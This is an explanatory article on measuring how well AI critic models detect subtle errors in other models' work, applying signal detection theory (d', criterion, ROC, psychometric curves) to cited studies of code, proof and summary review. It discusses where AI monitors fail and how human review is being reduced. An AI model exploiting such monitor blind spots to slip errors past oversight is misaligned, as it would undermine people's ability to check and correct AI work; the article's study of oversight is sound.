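# How Well AI Critics Detect Errors in Nearly Correct Outputs

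## What do AI critics do, and why do nearly correct outputs test them most?

An AI critic is a model that judges the output of another model, called the generator. The generator writes a program, a proof or a summary, and the critic reports whether anything is wrong with it. Papers also call the critic a verifier, judge, grader or overseer. One model can fill both roles, for example by writing code and then reviewing it. A critic can fail by passing a flawed output, meaning one with at least one real error, or by raising a false alarm on a correct one.

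A nearly correct output is correct except for a single small or inconspicuous error. We might expect critics to struggle with these outputs because there is so little to find. Whether critics do miss more of them has to be measured, and measuring it takes some care.

### Verdict, location and explanation

Suppose a programmer asks a generator for a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. The generator returns a function that tests only whether the year is "divisible by 4 but not by 100". A critic can give a verdict ("flawed"), locate the error by pointing to the condition that excludes every century year, and explain the error by noting that 2000 was a leap year but the function returns "no" for it.

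The verdict is the easiest of these to score, and also the easiest to get right for a bad reason. A critic that calls every output flawed catches every flawed output. A critic might also reject the leap-year function because it does not handle negative numbers, which nobody asked for. The verdict would be right, but the programmer would still not know that the function gets the year 2000 wrong.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) scored critics separately on judging whether a solution was sound and on identifying the error. One of its datasets pairs difficult science questions with wrong solutions, most of which experts had edited to make the errors subtle. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini did about equally well at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but GPT-4o was much worse than the other two at identifying the first error.

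*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 models, including recent ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to review short hardware designs written in Verilog, then checked the explanation behind each of the 1,309 correct detections. Two of the 12 models graded the explanations without knowing which reviewer had written them, a third settled disagreements, and a human checked every explanation labelled as false. In 94% of detections, the critic had cited the real defect. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled 74% of the buggy designs as buggy but correctly explained the bug in only 41% of them. On this kind of task, then, a score based only on verdicts is roughly accurate for strong critics but greatly overstates how well weak ones find bugs.

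Some researchers don't give critics credit for a verdict alone. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether critics detect that an answer relies on an outdated document, and it counts a fault as caught only if the critic names the document and gives as its reason that the document has been replaced. Training, however, can reward the verdict alone. In the reinforcement learning stage of *SWE-Critix* (2026), a critic for coding agents earns +1 when its yes or no agrees with the software tests and −1 otherwise, with no added reward for pointing to the right line.

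### Generating, judging and critiquing

Much of this work builds on *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so a rater who overlooks an error rewards it. Concerned about this, the OpenAI team trained models on human examples to do several tasks at once: summarize some aspect of a text, answer yes or no to whether a summary has flaws, and write a critique that describes a flaw.

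The researchers then asked people to find flaws in summaries, with or without eight model-written critiques. People with the critiques found about 50% more flaws. To check whether they were just accepting bad critiques, the researchers included summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw and recorded what it was. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The summaries' writers considered 71% of the criticisms valid when people had help and 73% when they didn't, so the gain did not come only from accepting bad critiques.

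The same paper compared how well a model generates, judges and critiques, which requires putting three rather different abilities on one scale. The researchers did this by having the model produce two answers to the same question and choosing between them:

- For generating, take an answer without choosing.
- For judging, keep the answer that the model's own yes-or-no score rates as less likely to be flawed.
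- For critiquing, have the model write a critique of each answer, let a human decide how severe the valid complaints are, and keep the answer that comes off better.

One measure is how often the chosen answer beats an unselected one. Generating a single answer, without choosing among several, scores 50% by construction. A perfect chooser among N answers scores 1 − 1/(2N). For two answers that is 75%, because half the time the better answer is the one the model would have given anyway.

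In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), judging and critiquing both beat generating, except on tasks the models could not do at all. Judging beat critiquing on summaries and 3-SAT puzzles (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula), but critiquing did better on six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions. The gap on summaries stayed about the same as models got larger. The paper concluded that the models "know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate".

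Saunders and colleagues suggested that the gap between judging and critiquing summaries might have another explanation. A model might recognize the style of a writer whose summaries tend to be weak and mark the summary down without finding anything wrong in it. But their method also favors critiquing, because a human discards invalid complaints before they count and judging gets no similar help. The true gap on summaries could therefore be larger than the measured one. These models are from 2022, so we can infer little about current critics from the size of the gap.

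### What people use critics for in 2026

Code review is the most visible use of AI critics. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built a critic that attaches comments to quoted passages of code, and commercial products followed. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reported that an automatic reviewer checks every pull request (a proposed change to a shared code base) at OpenAI, and that by October 2025 it handled more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests getting substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% with the AI reviewer. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, reported that in November 2026 Anthropic added Claude Ship, a set of agents that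 review pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub.

Often the critic and the generator are the same system. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, described a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. (A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey.)

Mathematicians use AI critics to check proofs. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) ran a few dozen published papers through AI models, which flagged mistakes in five papers, and the mistakes in all five were real. This suggests that the models raise few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many errors they missed.

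Critics also supply rewards in training by grading the generator's answers, and the generator learns from those grades. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this calls for a different critic from the one that reviews code for people. In training, they want the critic to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises false alarms. Human developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so for them the team deliberately let the critic miss some mistakes in order to reduce bad comments. A critic's catch rate therefore depends partly on what its builders wanted from it.

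### How big is an error?

The leap-year function shows why "nearly correct" is hard to define. Here are three wrong rules, scored over the 400 years from 1601 to 2000.

| Rule for a leap year | Years wrong | Which years |
|---|---|---|
| Every even year | 103 | The 100 even years not divisible by 4, plus 1700, 1800 and 1900 |
| Every year divisible by 4 | 3 | 1700, 1800 and 1900 |
| Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | 1 | 2000 |

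Error size means distance from a correct output on a stated scale. If the scale is the number of years a leap-year rule misclassifies, "divisible by 4 but not by 100" is the closest to correct.

The leap-year rule with the century exception may well be the more harmful one, however. Software that only handles dates from 1901 to 2099 can treat every year divisible by 4 as a leap year and never make a mistake. If it also applies the century exception, it leaves out 29 February 2000, which is a problem for anyone born that day.

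How easily a reader notices the error is a separate matter. "Every even year" fails on 2026, the first year most people would try. "Divisible by 4" omits a well-known exception, so a reader who knows the calendar will look for it. The rule that includes the century exception looks like the work of someone who has already thought about exceptions, and I would guess that more readers accept it.

An error's size can also be measured by the amount of text that differs from a correct version, but a small difference in text can make most results wrong. Changing one symbol in the fully correct leap-year rule, so that the code tests for years *not* divisible by 4 and keeps the other conditions, is about the smallest error possible in characters, yet it makes the result wrong for 396 of the 400 years.

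Real code has the same property. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a live service's login system. The AI reviewer flagged it, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone. Mahmud tested 12 critics more systematically on 42 circuit designs, each with two buggy versions. One version had a real bug from a code-writing model, and the other had a single operator deliberately changed. The critics missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that this is because a swapped operator is a single visible token, whereas the model's own bug sits inside code that the model generated to look right. Misses were rare for both kinds of bug, though. On the full benchmark, 11 of the 12 critics missed at most 3.5% of bugs, and rejecting correct designs was by far the more common mistake.

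### Three meanings of "approaching correctness"

Saying that a generator's work is approaching correctness may mean that its errors are getting smaller. For example, a generator that used to give the leap year rule as "every even year" now writes "divisible by 4". To test critics on this, researchers need outputs that are alike except for the size of their errors, measured on a stated scale. They then record the hit rate (the share of flawed outputs that the critic flags) at each size.

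They may instead mean that fewer outputs are flawed. The generator still writes "every even year" when it fails, but it now fails once in a thousand attempts instead of once in ten. Each flawed output is as easy to catch as before, so the critic's hit rate need not change, although false alarms will make up more of what it flags. The relevant measure is the flaw rate, the share of outputs that are flawed before any checking, which the critic's own flags estimate poorly.

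Or they may mean that a stronger generator leaves errors of a different kind. For example, it might write the Gregorian leap-year rule correctly but apply it to English parish records from 1700, when England still used the Julian calendar and 1700 was a leap year. The code implements the rule correctly but assumes the wrong calendar. To study this, researchers need to give the same critic work from weaker and stronger generators on the same tasks, including correct work from each to measure any change in false alarms.

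A recent result from mathematics shows how easily these get mixed up. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), on the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts, ETH Zurich mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes how he and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol search for counterexamples to the main theorems of recent papers. The model reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, and in 1.5% of 137 papers from August and September 2026.

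Gehrunger favors the explanation that there were fewer flawed papers because authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Gehrunger also allows that errors in partly AI-written arguments may be harder for a model to find, in which case some of the improvement isn't real. The errors may also have become milder: among papers where the model found any problem, the share with a major one fell from about 9% to under 4%. A falling count of detected errors is compatible with all three explanations, and 1.5% of 137 papers is only two papers, so it would be unwise to draw firm conclusions.

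### Why this matters for oversight

Oversight here means people's ability to check and correct what AI systems produce. Work that reaches a critic has usually passed other filters, such as a compiler, a set of tests or the generator's own revisions. Each filter removes the errors it can detect, so a disproportionate share of the remaining errors are hard to detect. Improving the generator has a similar effect if it eliminates crude mistakes first.

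People are also reading less of the work themselves. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that the team has moved most of the reading to machines. A second agent reviews each change before the pull request is opened, and further agents review it afterwards. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, so for some changes there is no human reviewer to catch what the AI critics miss. The results so far look good. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%, although the revert rate only reflects problems that somebody noticed.

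There is some direct evidence that better generators make a critic's job harder. Saunders and colleagues found that fewer than 15% of summaries from their weakest models had no flaw that human readers could find, compared with over 30% from their best. Even among summaries with a known flaw, those from larger models were harder to critique. But larger models were also better critics, and in summarization their critiques improved faster than their summaries became harder to critique.

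Trębacz and colleagues saw a related pattern in code. Their reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, found a smaller share of the known problems in code that Codex had generated than in code that people had written, and its performance on generated code fell faster when it had less computation. An earlier AI reviewer had raised all of the known problems and people had confirmed them, so the test could not include errors too subtle for that earlier reviewer to catch.

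## How can a critic's discrimination be separated from its bias?

Builders sometimes let a critic miss errors on purpose, as OpenAI did with its code reviewer, so a low catch rate doesn't show how well a critic can detect errors. The critic may be unable to tell flawed outputs from correct ones, or it may detect signs of a problem but need stronger evidence before it flags the output. Different instructions may be enough to fix the second problem, but the first requires a more capable critic.

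Psychologists had the same problem when they tested whether people could hear faint tones. A listener who often says "yes" may have sharp hearing, or may just tend to say "yes" when unsure. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the early 1950s, measures the two separately.

### Two distributions and a threshold

We can model a critic as giving each output a single number, the evidence, for how suspicious it looks. Flawed outputs score higher on average, but a correct program with a confusing layout can score higher than a tidy one with a bug. If we plot the evidence for many correct outputs and many flawed ones, we get two overlapping humps.

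The critic flags an output when the evidence exceeds some threshold, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Critic flags it | Critic passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed output | Hit | Miss |
| Correct output | False alarm | Correct pass |

Each row adds up to 100%, so the whole table can be recovered from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of correct outputs that the critic flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. It doesn't change the distance between the humps, which measures how well the critic tells flawed outputs from correct ones.

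The simplest version of the theory assumes that both humps are normal curves with the same spread, and uses that spread as the unit of measurement. Put the average correct output at 0, the average flawed output at d' and the threshold at k. The function z(p) gives the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the area below it, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. A share F of correct outputs lies above k, so k = −z(F). A share H of flawed outputs lies above k, so k is also d' − z(H). Setting these equal gives the discrimination:

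d' = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the humps, k − d'/2, which works out as:

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

A critic with c = 0 misses flawed outputs as often as it flags correct ones. A critic with a positive c is lenient, and one with a negative c is quick to flag. When c is 0, a critic judges 69% of each kind of output correctly if its d' is 1, 84% if its d' is 2, and 93% if its d' is 3.

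Here are two invented critics.

| Critic | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.84 | −1.28 | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.33 | 1.64 | −0.44 | 2.08 | −0.60 |

B discriminates no better than A. Its hit rate is higher because it flags outputs more readily, including a third of the correct ones. If A lowered its threshold until it too flagged 33% of correct outputs, it would catch about 95% of the flawed ones. The gap of 0.04 in d' is well within sampling error, since with 100 flawed and 100 correct outputs the standard error of each d' would be more than 0.2. B may still be the one to use where a missed error would do serious harm, but lowering A's threshold would work as well. Real critics show the same pattern. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traced a drop in the accuracy of AI overseers to a shift in c rather than a fall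 in d'.

d' can also be negative. *Signal Detection*, an online tutorial, describes a construction worker who sues an employer over total deafness and takes a hearing test. The worker reports a tone on 50% of the silent trials but on only 10% of the trials with a quiet tone, for a d' of −1.28. Someone who heard nothing would respond at about the same rate to both, so the worker is probably faking. By the same logic, a critic that reliably flags correct outputs more often than flawed ones can tell them apart, even though its verdicts are worse than useless.

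### Papers that count "correct" as the positive class

The flaw is the signal in all of these formulas, but many papers on AI judges treat "correct" as the positive class. Their true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that the critic passes, and their true negative rate (TNR) is the share of flawed outputs that it flags. To convert:

- H = TNR
- F = 1 − TPR

Such a paper would report a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.80 for Critic A. Computing d' under the paper's own convention gives the same value, because z(1 − p) = −z(p) and the two sign changes cancel. But the criterion c changes from +0.22 to −0.22, because a critic that is reluctant to call outputs flawed is biased toward calling them correct.

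Other papers report only error rates. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models judge whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. For the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, they report a false acceptance rate of 0.786 and a sum of 0.908 for the false acceptance and false rejection rates. H is therefore 1 − 0.786 = 0.214 and F is 0.908 − 0.786 = 0.122, which gives a d' of about 0.37 and a c of about +0.98. The model accepts most answers and barely distinguishes those that agree with the reference from those that don't.

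The term "sensitivity" is also ambiguous. In signal detection theory it means d', but in medicine and machine learning it means the true positive rate, which may be H or 1 − F depending on which class counts as positive.

### Hit rate as a function of error size

To find out whether critics miss more errors as the errors shrink, researchers can plot the hit rate against error size. Psychologists call this a psychometric function, and usually plot it against something like the loudness of a tone. The standard formula, as in *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research*, is:

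hit rate at size x = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · S(x)

S(x) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The formula has four things to estimate:

- The floor, γ, is the false-alarm rate. As an error shrinks to nothing, the flawed output turns into a correct one, so the hit rate falls to F and not to zero.
- The ceiling is 1 − λ, where λ is the lapse rate: the share of errors that the critic misses however large they are.
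- The midpoint is the error size at which S(x) reaches one half. Psychologists call this size the threshold, which invites confusion with the critic's threshold for flagging.
- The slope describes how quickly the hit rate rises around the midpoint.

An experiment in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) gives an example of lapses. Yang and Wang gave 12 models engineering problems, some of them physically impossible, such as a steel beam that had to carry more than its collapse load. The flaw is in the request rather than in another model's work, but its size is known exactly, as the percentage by which the load exceeds the limit. Gemini 4 Argon gave no answer for 15 of the 20 impossible beams, ten times because it ran out of time and five times because of errors in the software running it. Yang and Wang count these non-answers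 as misses, but they are weak evidence about whether the model can detect the flaw.

Not every miss on a large error is a lapse, though. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* uses the term only for mistakes that remain where the curve flattens, because an observer may also fail a test's easiest items when even those are too hard. A critic that misses 10% of the largest errors in a benchmark might catch them all if they were larger.

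Signal detection theory predicts the shape of the curve. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015), a paper on human vision, models d' as a single increasing function of signal strength and adds a fixed criterion. In the notation used here, with Φ as the inverse of z, the hit rate at size x is Φ(d'(x) + z(F)). The table shows the hit rates for false-alarm rates (F) of 0.025, 0.10 and 0.40, which the paper also uses.

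| d' at this error size | H if F = 0.025 | H if F = 0.10 | H if F = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.60 |

In the column with F = 0.10, the hit rate falls by 19 percentage points as d' drops from 3 to 2 and by 37 points as d' drops from 2 to 1. The second fall is almost twice as large, although discrimination declines by the same amount in both steps. A steep fall in a plot of hit rates is therefore weak evidence that a critic has suddenly lost ability.

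If the critic's discrimination fell sharply, d' would stay near 3 for errors down to some size and then drop to almost zero for errors only slightly smaller, taking the hit rate from 0.96 almost straight to 0.10. Yang and Wang found something like this with Claude Fable 5.1. The model rejected none of six beams loaded 0.03% over the collapse limit and all six loaded 0.1% over it, without rejecting any of 30 valid beams. With only six beams per level, the 95% intervals for the rejection rates reach up to 39% at the smaller overload and down to 61% at the larger, but a gradual decline would rarely produce that pattern. In the study's main set of problems, however, the same model missed four of eight beams that were between 0.3% and 1% over the limit and one of the 12 that were further over, so 0.1% is not a general boundary of what it can detect.

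How sharply d' appears to fall also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis, so claims about sharpness need to state the scale. If d' drops by the same amount each time the size of the error halves, the decline is a straight line on a logarithmic scale but looks like a collapse near zero on a linear one.

The table also shows why the error size at which a critic catches half of the errors is a poor measure of its discrimination. A critic with F = 0.025 catches half when d' reaches 1.96, one with F = 0.10 when d' reaches 1.28, and one with F = 0.40 when d' reaches only 0.25. Lesmes and colleagues instead define the threshold as the signal strength at which d' equals 1, which doesn't depend on how readily the observer says "yes".

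### Why it helps to mix error sizes

Suppose researchers shuffle large errors, small errors and correct outputs together, and the critic judges each one separately under the same prompt. The critic doesn't know in advance whether it is looking at a large error, a small one or none, so it cannot set a different threshold for each. One threshold applies to everything, and there is one false-alarm rate. The difference in discrimination between large and small errors is then:

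(z(H for large errors) − z(F)) − (z(H for small errors) − z(F)) = z(H for large errors) − z(H for small errors)

The false-alarm rate, F, cancels out when d' for small errors is compared with d' for large ones. If the hit rate is lower for small errors, d' is lower too, and bias cannot explain the difference because the same bias applies to both.

A single false-alarm rate can serve for both small and large errors only if nothing else tells the critic which kind of output it is checking. If the small errors are all in long legal contracts and the large ones in short programs, the critic might well apply a different threshold to contracts. Researchers would then need correct contracts and correct programs to measure each false-alarm rate separately. The best design pairs every flawed output with a copy that is identical except for the error. Researchers who test small and large errors in separate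 batches, or take them from separate benchmarks, can't assume that the critic applies the same threshold to both.

The threshold's distance from the average correct output, −z(F), is a better measure than c for comparing a critic's bias across error sizes. Because c is measured from the midpoint between the humps, it changes as the hump for flawed outputs moves toward the hump for correct ones. With F fixed at 0.10, the threshold stays at 1.28 above the average correct output, but as d' falls through 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, c rises through −0.22, 0.28, 0.78 and 1.03. Someone reading only the c values would conclude that the critic becomes more lenient toward small errors, although its threshold has not moved. Some authors already use "criterion" to mean −z(F). For a hit rate of 0.82 and a false-alarm rate of 0.24, *Signal Detection* gives a criterion of 0.71, while the formula for c gives −0.10.

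### ROC curves and unequal variances

A critic's H and F give one point on a graph with false alarms (F) on the horizontal axis and hits (H) on the vertical axis. Changing only the critic's threshold moves the point along a curve called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A critic that cannot discriminate stays on the diagonal, where H = F. Critics A and B are at different points on almost the same curve.

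The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the critic rates a randomly chosen flawed output as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 0.5. If the suspicion scores for flawed and correct outputs follow normal distributions with equal variance, AUC = Φ(d'/√2), which is about 0.93 for both A and B. Unlike d', AUC doesn't require the distributions to have any particular shape.

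Separating discrimination from bias requires measuring the critic at more than one threshold for flagging errors. Researchers usually do this by asking the critic how confident it is and varying the confidence level that separates "flag" from "pass". This works only if the critic's confidence tends to be higher when its judgments are right. Qwen3-Next-80B, one of the models Chen and colleagues tested, reported almost the same average confidence when it wrongly rejected correct work (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted it (94.9).

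The extra points matter because the two humps may not be equally wide. Flawed outputs probably vary more than correct ones, since some have a glaring error and others a tiny one. Suppose correct outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and flawed outputs have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A critic with a threshold of 0.5 has H = 0.84 and F = 0.31, for a d' of 1.5. The same critic with a threshold of 2 has H = 0.50 and F = 0.02, for a d' of 2.0. The usual formula makes the critic look better when it flags fewer outputs, although the evidence is the same. A modest difference in d' between two critics with very different criteria could therefore come from the formula.

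Plotting z(H) against z(F) reveals the problem. If both humps are normal, the points fall on a straight line whose slope, s, is the spread of the correct hump divided by the spread of the flawed one. Equal humps give a slope of 1, and in this example the slope is 0.67. A corrected measure, d_a, uses the slope:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) · (z(H) − s · z(F))

It comes out at 1.57 for both thresholds.

### What balanced accuracy and H − F leave out

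Many papers summarize a critic by its balanced accuracy, the average of H and 1 − F. Others use H − F, known as Youden's J. Each is a rescaling of the other, so both rank critics identically. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) makes a good case for these measures when the aim is to compare generators. If a share r of a generator's outputs is flawed, the critic flags a share H · r + F · (1 − r) of all its outputs. The difference between two generators' flag rates is therefore the difference between their true flaw rates multiplied by H − F. Critic A would shrink a true gap of 10 percentage points to 7, and critic B would shrink it to 6.2.

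So A is the better tool for that job as things stand. But its higher balanced accuracy, 0.85 against 0.81 for B, doesn't mean that A is better at telling errors from correct outputs. With equal humps, H − F is highest when c is 0, so a critic scores lower if it is either lenient or quick to flag. The score also doesn't show which of the two it is. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models with nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on a test of when to call a tool. Gemma 2 9B rarely called the tool even when it should have, and Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time, including many times when it shouldn't have.

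The measures can disagree about which critic is better. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 200 of which had violations. The first judge caught 50 violations and raised 20 false alarms. The second caught 40 and raised no false alarms. H − F favors the first judge, 0.225 to 0.20, but d' favors the second, whose d' is infinite because z(0) is minus infinity.

The usual fix is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of outputs before dividing. Zero false alarms on 800 responses then becomes a rate of 0.5/801, or about 0.0006. With this correction, the cautious judge has a d' of about 2.4 and the other about 1.3, which reverses their ranking. The cautious judge would still rank higher if its true false-alarm rate were 3 in 800, roughly the highest rate compatible with seeing none. If the equal-variance assumption holds, the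 cautious judge is much better than the other at telling flawed outputs from correct ones and simply flags less often, but one point per judge is not enough to check that assumption.

Corrected d' values also depend on the size of the test. If a critic has a hit rate of 0.80 and no false alarms, its d' is about 2.8 on a test with 20 correct outputs and about 3.65 on a test with 200. So for critics that make almost no mistakes of one kind, d' partly reflects how many outputs the researchers used. Using harder test items, or more of them, is a better solution than any correction.

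### Temperature is not a pure criterion shift

Temperature looks like it could shift a model's criterion without changing its discrimination. At low temperatures, a model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and at high temperatures it picks less likely words more often. The model's scores for each word stay the same, much as a listener's hearing stays the same when an experimenter pays more for a correct "yes".

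*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether temperature only moves a model's criterion, in which case AUC would stay constant. The test used three models: Llama 3 8B with and without instruction tuning, and an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. Each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. The signal was a correct answer, and the evidence was the average log-probability that the model gave to the words of its own answer.

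Raising the temperature changed both AUC and c. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.15, depending on the model and the set of questions, even though the models were not getting better at answering. On one set of questions, the untuned Llama's accuracy fell from 59% to 34% while its AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.86. Cacioli attributes this to temperature changing the answer being judged, whereas paying a human listener does not change what the listener judges. Higher temperatures also spread out the log-probabilities, which moved correct and incorrect answers further apart on that scale without adding any knowledge.

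This may not carry over to critics. A critic judges existing work, so the output being judged stays the same at every temperature. But if the critic writes out its reasoning before its verdict, that reasoning will differ on each run, so the evidence can still change. Even for a critic that gives only a one-word verdict, changing the temperature is the wrong way to adjust bias. Raising it pulls the probability of every verdict toward 50%, which makes confident flags and confident passes less reliable and lowers d'. The critic stays evenly split on any output where it was evenly split before.

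Cacioli also found unequal variances throughout. The slopes of the z(H) against z(F) plots ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 across the main comparisons, which means the evidence for correct answers varied more than the evidence for incorrect ones. The slope for human recognition memory is typically about 0.80. The models were small and older, and the task was not criticism, but the results are a good reason not to assume that the equal-variance formula holds for language models.

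### Reading slope and crossing point from a yes-rate

FlipAct, the test that Dong and colleagues published in October 2026, comes closer to a psychometric function. Each of its 1,880 questions describes a situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. The situation is some number of steps from normal, and the tool moves it by one to three steps. A rule scores the tool by how many steps closer to normal it would bring the situation. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one. The right answer is "yes" whenever the score is above zero.

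Dong and colleagues plot how often a model answers "yes" at each score and fit an S-shaped curve. The slope measures sensitivity, and the score at which the curve crosses 50% measures the criterion. They tested 44 open models. Within most families, larger models had steeper slopes. The criterion was harder to predict. The curves for two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, identical in size, crossed 50% at scores of +2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models whose crossing point could be determined with reasoning switched off, 18 were conservative, meaning they answered "yes" less often than the rule warranted.

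The raw yes-rates show that most models responded to the sign of the score but not its size, a pattern that the fitted curves hide. The yes-rate jumped between −1 and 0 and was flat on either side, and no model answered "yes" reliably more often at +3 than at +1. A simple step predicted the models' answers to new questions as well as the S-shaped curve did. A critic could behave the same way, with one hit rate for anything it recognizes as an error and another for everything else. A fitted slope would then falsely suggest that its hit rate rises gradually with error size, so researchers should show the raw hit rates along with the fit.

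The crossing point, too, depends on discrimination as well as bias. Its correlation with c/d' was 0.999, so a model that discriminates poorly gets a more extreme crossing point for the same c. In nine of the 21 models, the yes-rate never reached 50%, so the crossing point is extrapolated from the fitted curve.

A model can seem cautious partly because it tends to answer "no" however a question is worded. Dong and colleagues tested for this by also asking reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. A preference for answering "no" explained nearly all of the apparent conservatism in four of the 16 models tested, while the other 12 remained conservative after accounting for it. Anyone testing a critic can run the same check by asking both "Is this correct?" and "Is this flawed?" about the same output. If the critic answers "no" to both, a preference for that word is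 affecting its answers.

The study also found that the criterion can move by itself. The researchers nudged the internal activations of four models toward "yes" and then trained each original model to imitate its nudged copy. The crossing point moved toward "yes" in all four, with no significant change in sensitivity. Training on the right answers raised accuracy by 17 to 24 percentage points and changed both the crossing point and sensitivity. So developers can change a critic's bias without significantly changing its discrimination. But a criterion measured on one task may not hold on another. Crossing points on FlipAct did not correlate with c on the tool-calling test, so a critic's leniency toward code may be a poor predictor of its leniency toward proofs.

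### Where the theory fits text critics badly

The theory assumes that the critic reduces everything it notices to one number. Cacioli's results give a reason to doubt this. Log-probabilities barely separated the models' own wrong answers from correct answers taken from the answer key (d_a was about 0), but they clearly separated the correct answers from wrong answers drawn at random from elsewhere (d_a was between 1.7 and 3.4). The log-probability reflected both how true an answer was and how natural it was for the model, and the models' own mistakes were very natural for them. A critic's suspicion may likewise mix signs of a real error with clumsy style, unusual formatting or excessive length. If so, its d' describes only one particular collection of outputs, and it could drop because the flawed outputs became better written, even if the errors were just as visible.

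The noise is different too. A person who hears the same faint tone twenty times will detect it on some trials and not on others, and the theory grew out of that kind of variation. Critics mostly repeat themselves. Zhang and Martinez collected ten verdicts per item from each of their seven models, and on the half-correct, half-incorrect portion of their data the correlation between verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The number of independent verdicts that N repeated ones are worth is:

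N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. Ten verdicts were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, and since the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, a thousand verdicts on the same item would be worth at most two.

A test with 100 outputs and ten calls on each is therefore much closer to 100 trials than to 1,000, and an analysis that treats the calls as independent will produce margins of error that are far too small. Chen and colleagues avoid this by grouping repeated runs by item when they compute theirs. For the same reason, most of the spread in the two humps comes from differences between outputs, so two critics' values of d' are comparable only if both judged the same outputs, or at least outputs of the same kind and difficulty.

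Adding different critics helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families classified the logical relations between sentences, and their errors overlapped so much that the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. Testing on more outputs, both flawed and correct, improves the precision of a d' estimate much more than adding calls or judges.

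## Do critics miss more errors as the errors get smaller?

When researchers vary only how large or conspicuous an error is, critics usually miss more of the smaller or less conspicuous ones. In the best-documented case, this happens mostly because critics get worse at telling flawed work from correct work, not because they become more reluctant to flag errors. But size is only a rough guide to what critics will miss. They overlook some very large errors, and on one set of engineering problems the strongest models of late 2026 caught every flaw while some slightly older ones caught very few.

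### Three ways to vary the size of an error

The most direct way to test this is to plant errors by changing one thing in a piece of correct work and keeping the original for comparison. Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tiny Moves* with 20 biological pathways, written as lists of biochemical reactions. They swapped one molecule for another, reversed a relationship (so that a protein inhibits what it actually activates) or inserted a step that did not belong. Each kind of error had an easy and a hard version. An easy swap might put in an enzyme that obviously cannot catalyze the reaction, while a hard one might replace a protein with a closely related one. A language model drafted the errors, and two experts corrected the drafts.

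Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, changed one value or assumption in a mechanics problem to make the situation it describes impossible. The flaw is in the question, as in their work on overloaded beams. They also built 21 pairs of worked solutions, each with one correct solution and one containing a single wrong step, and recorded where the two first diverge.

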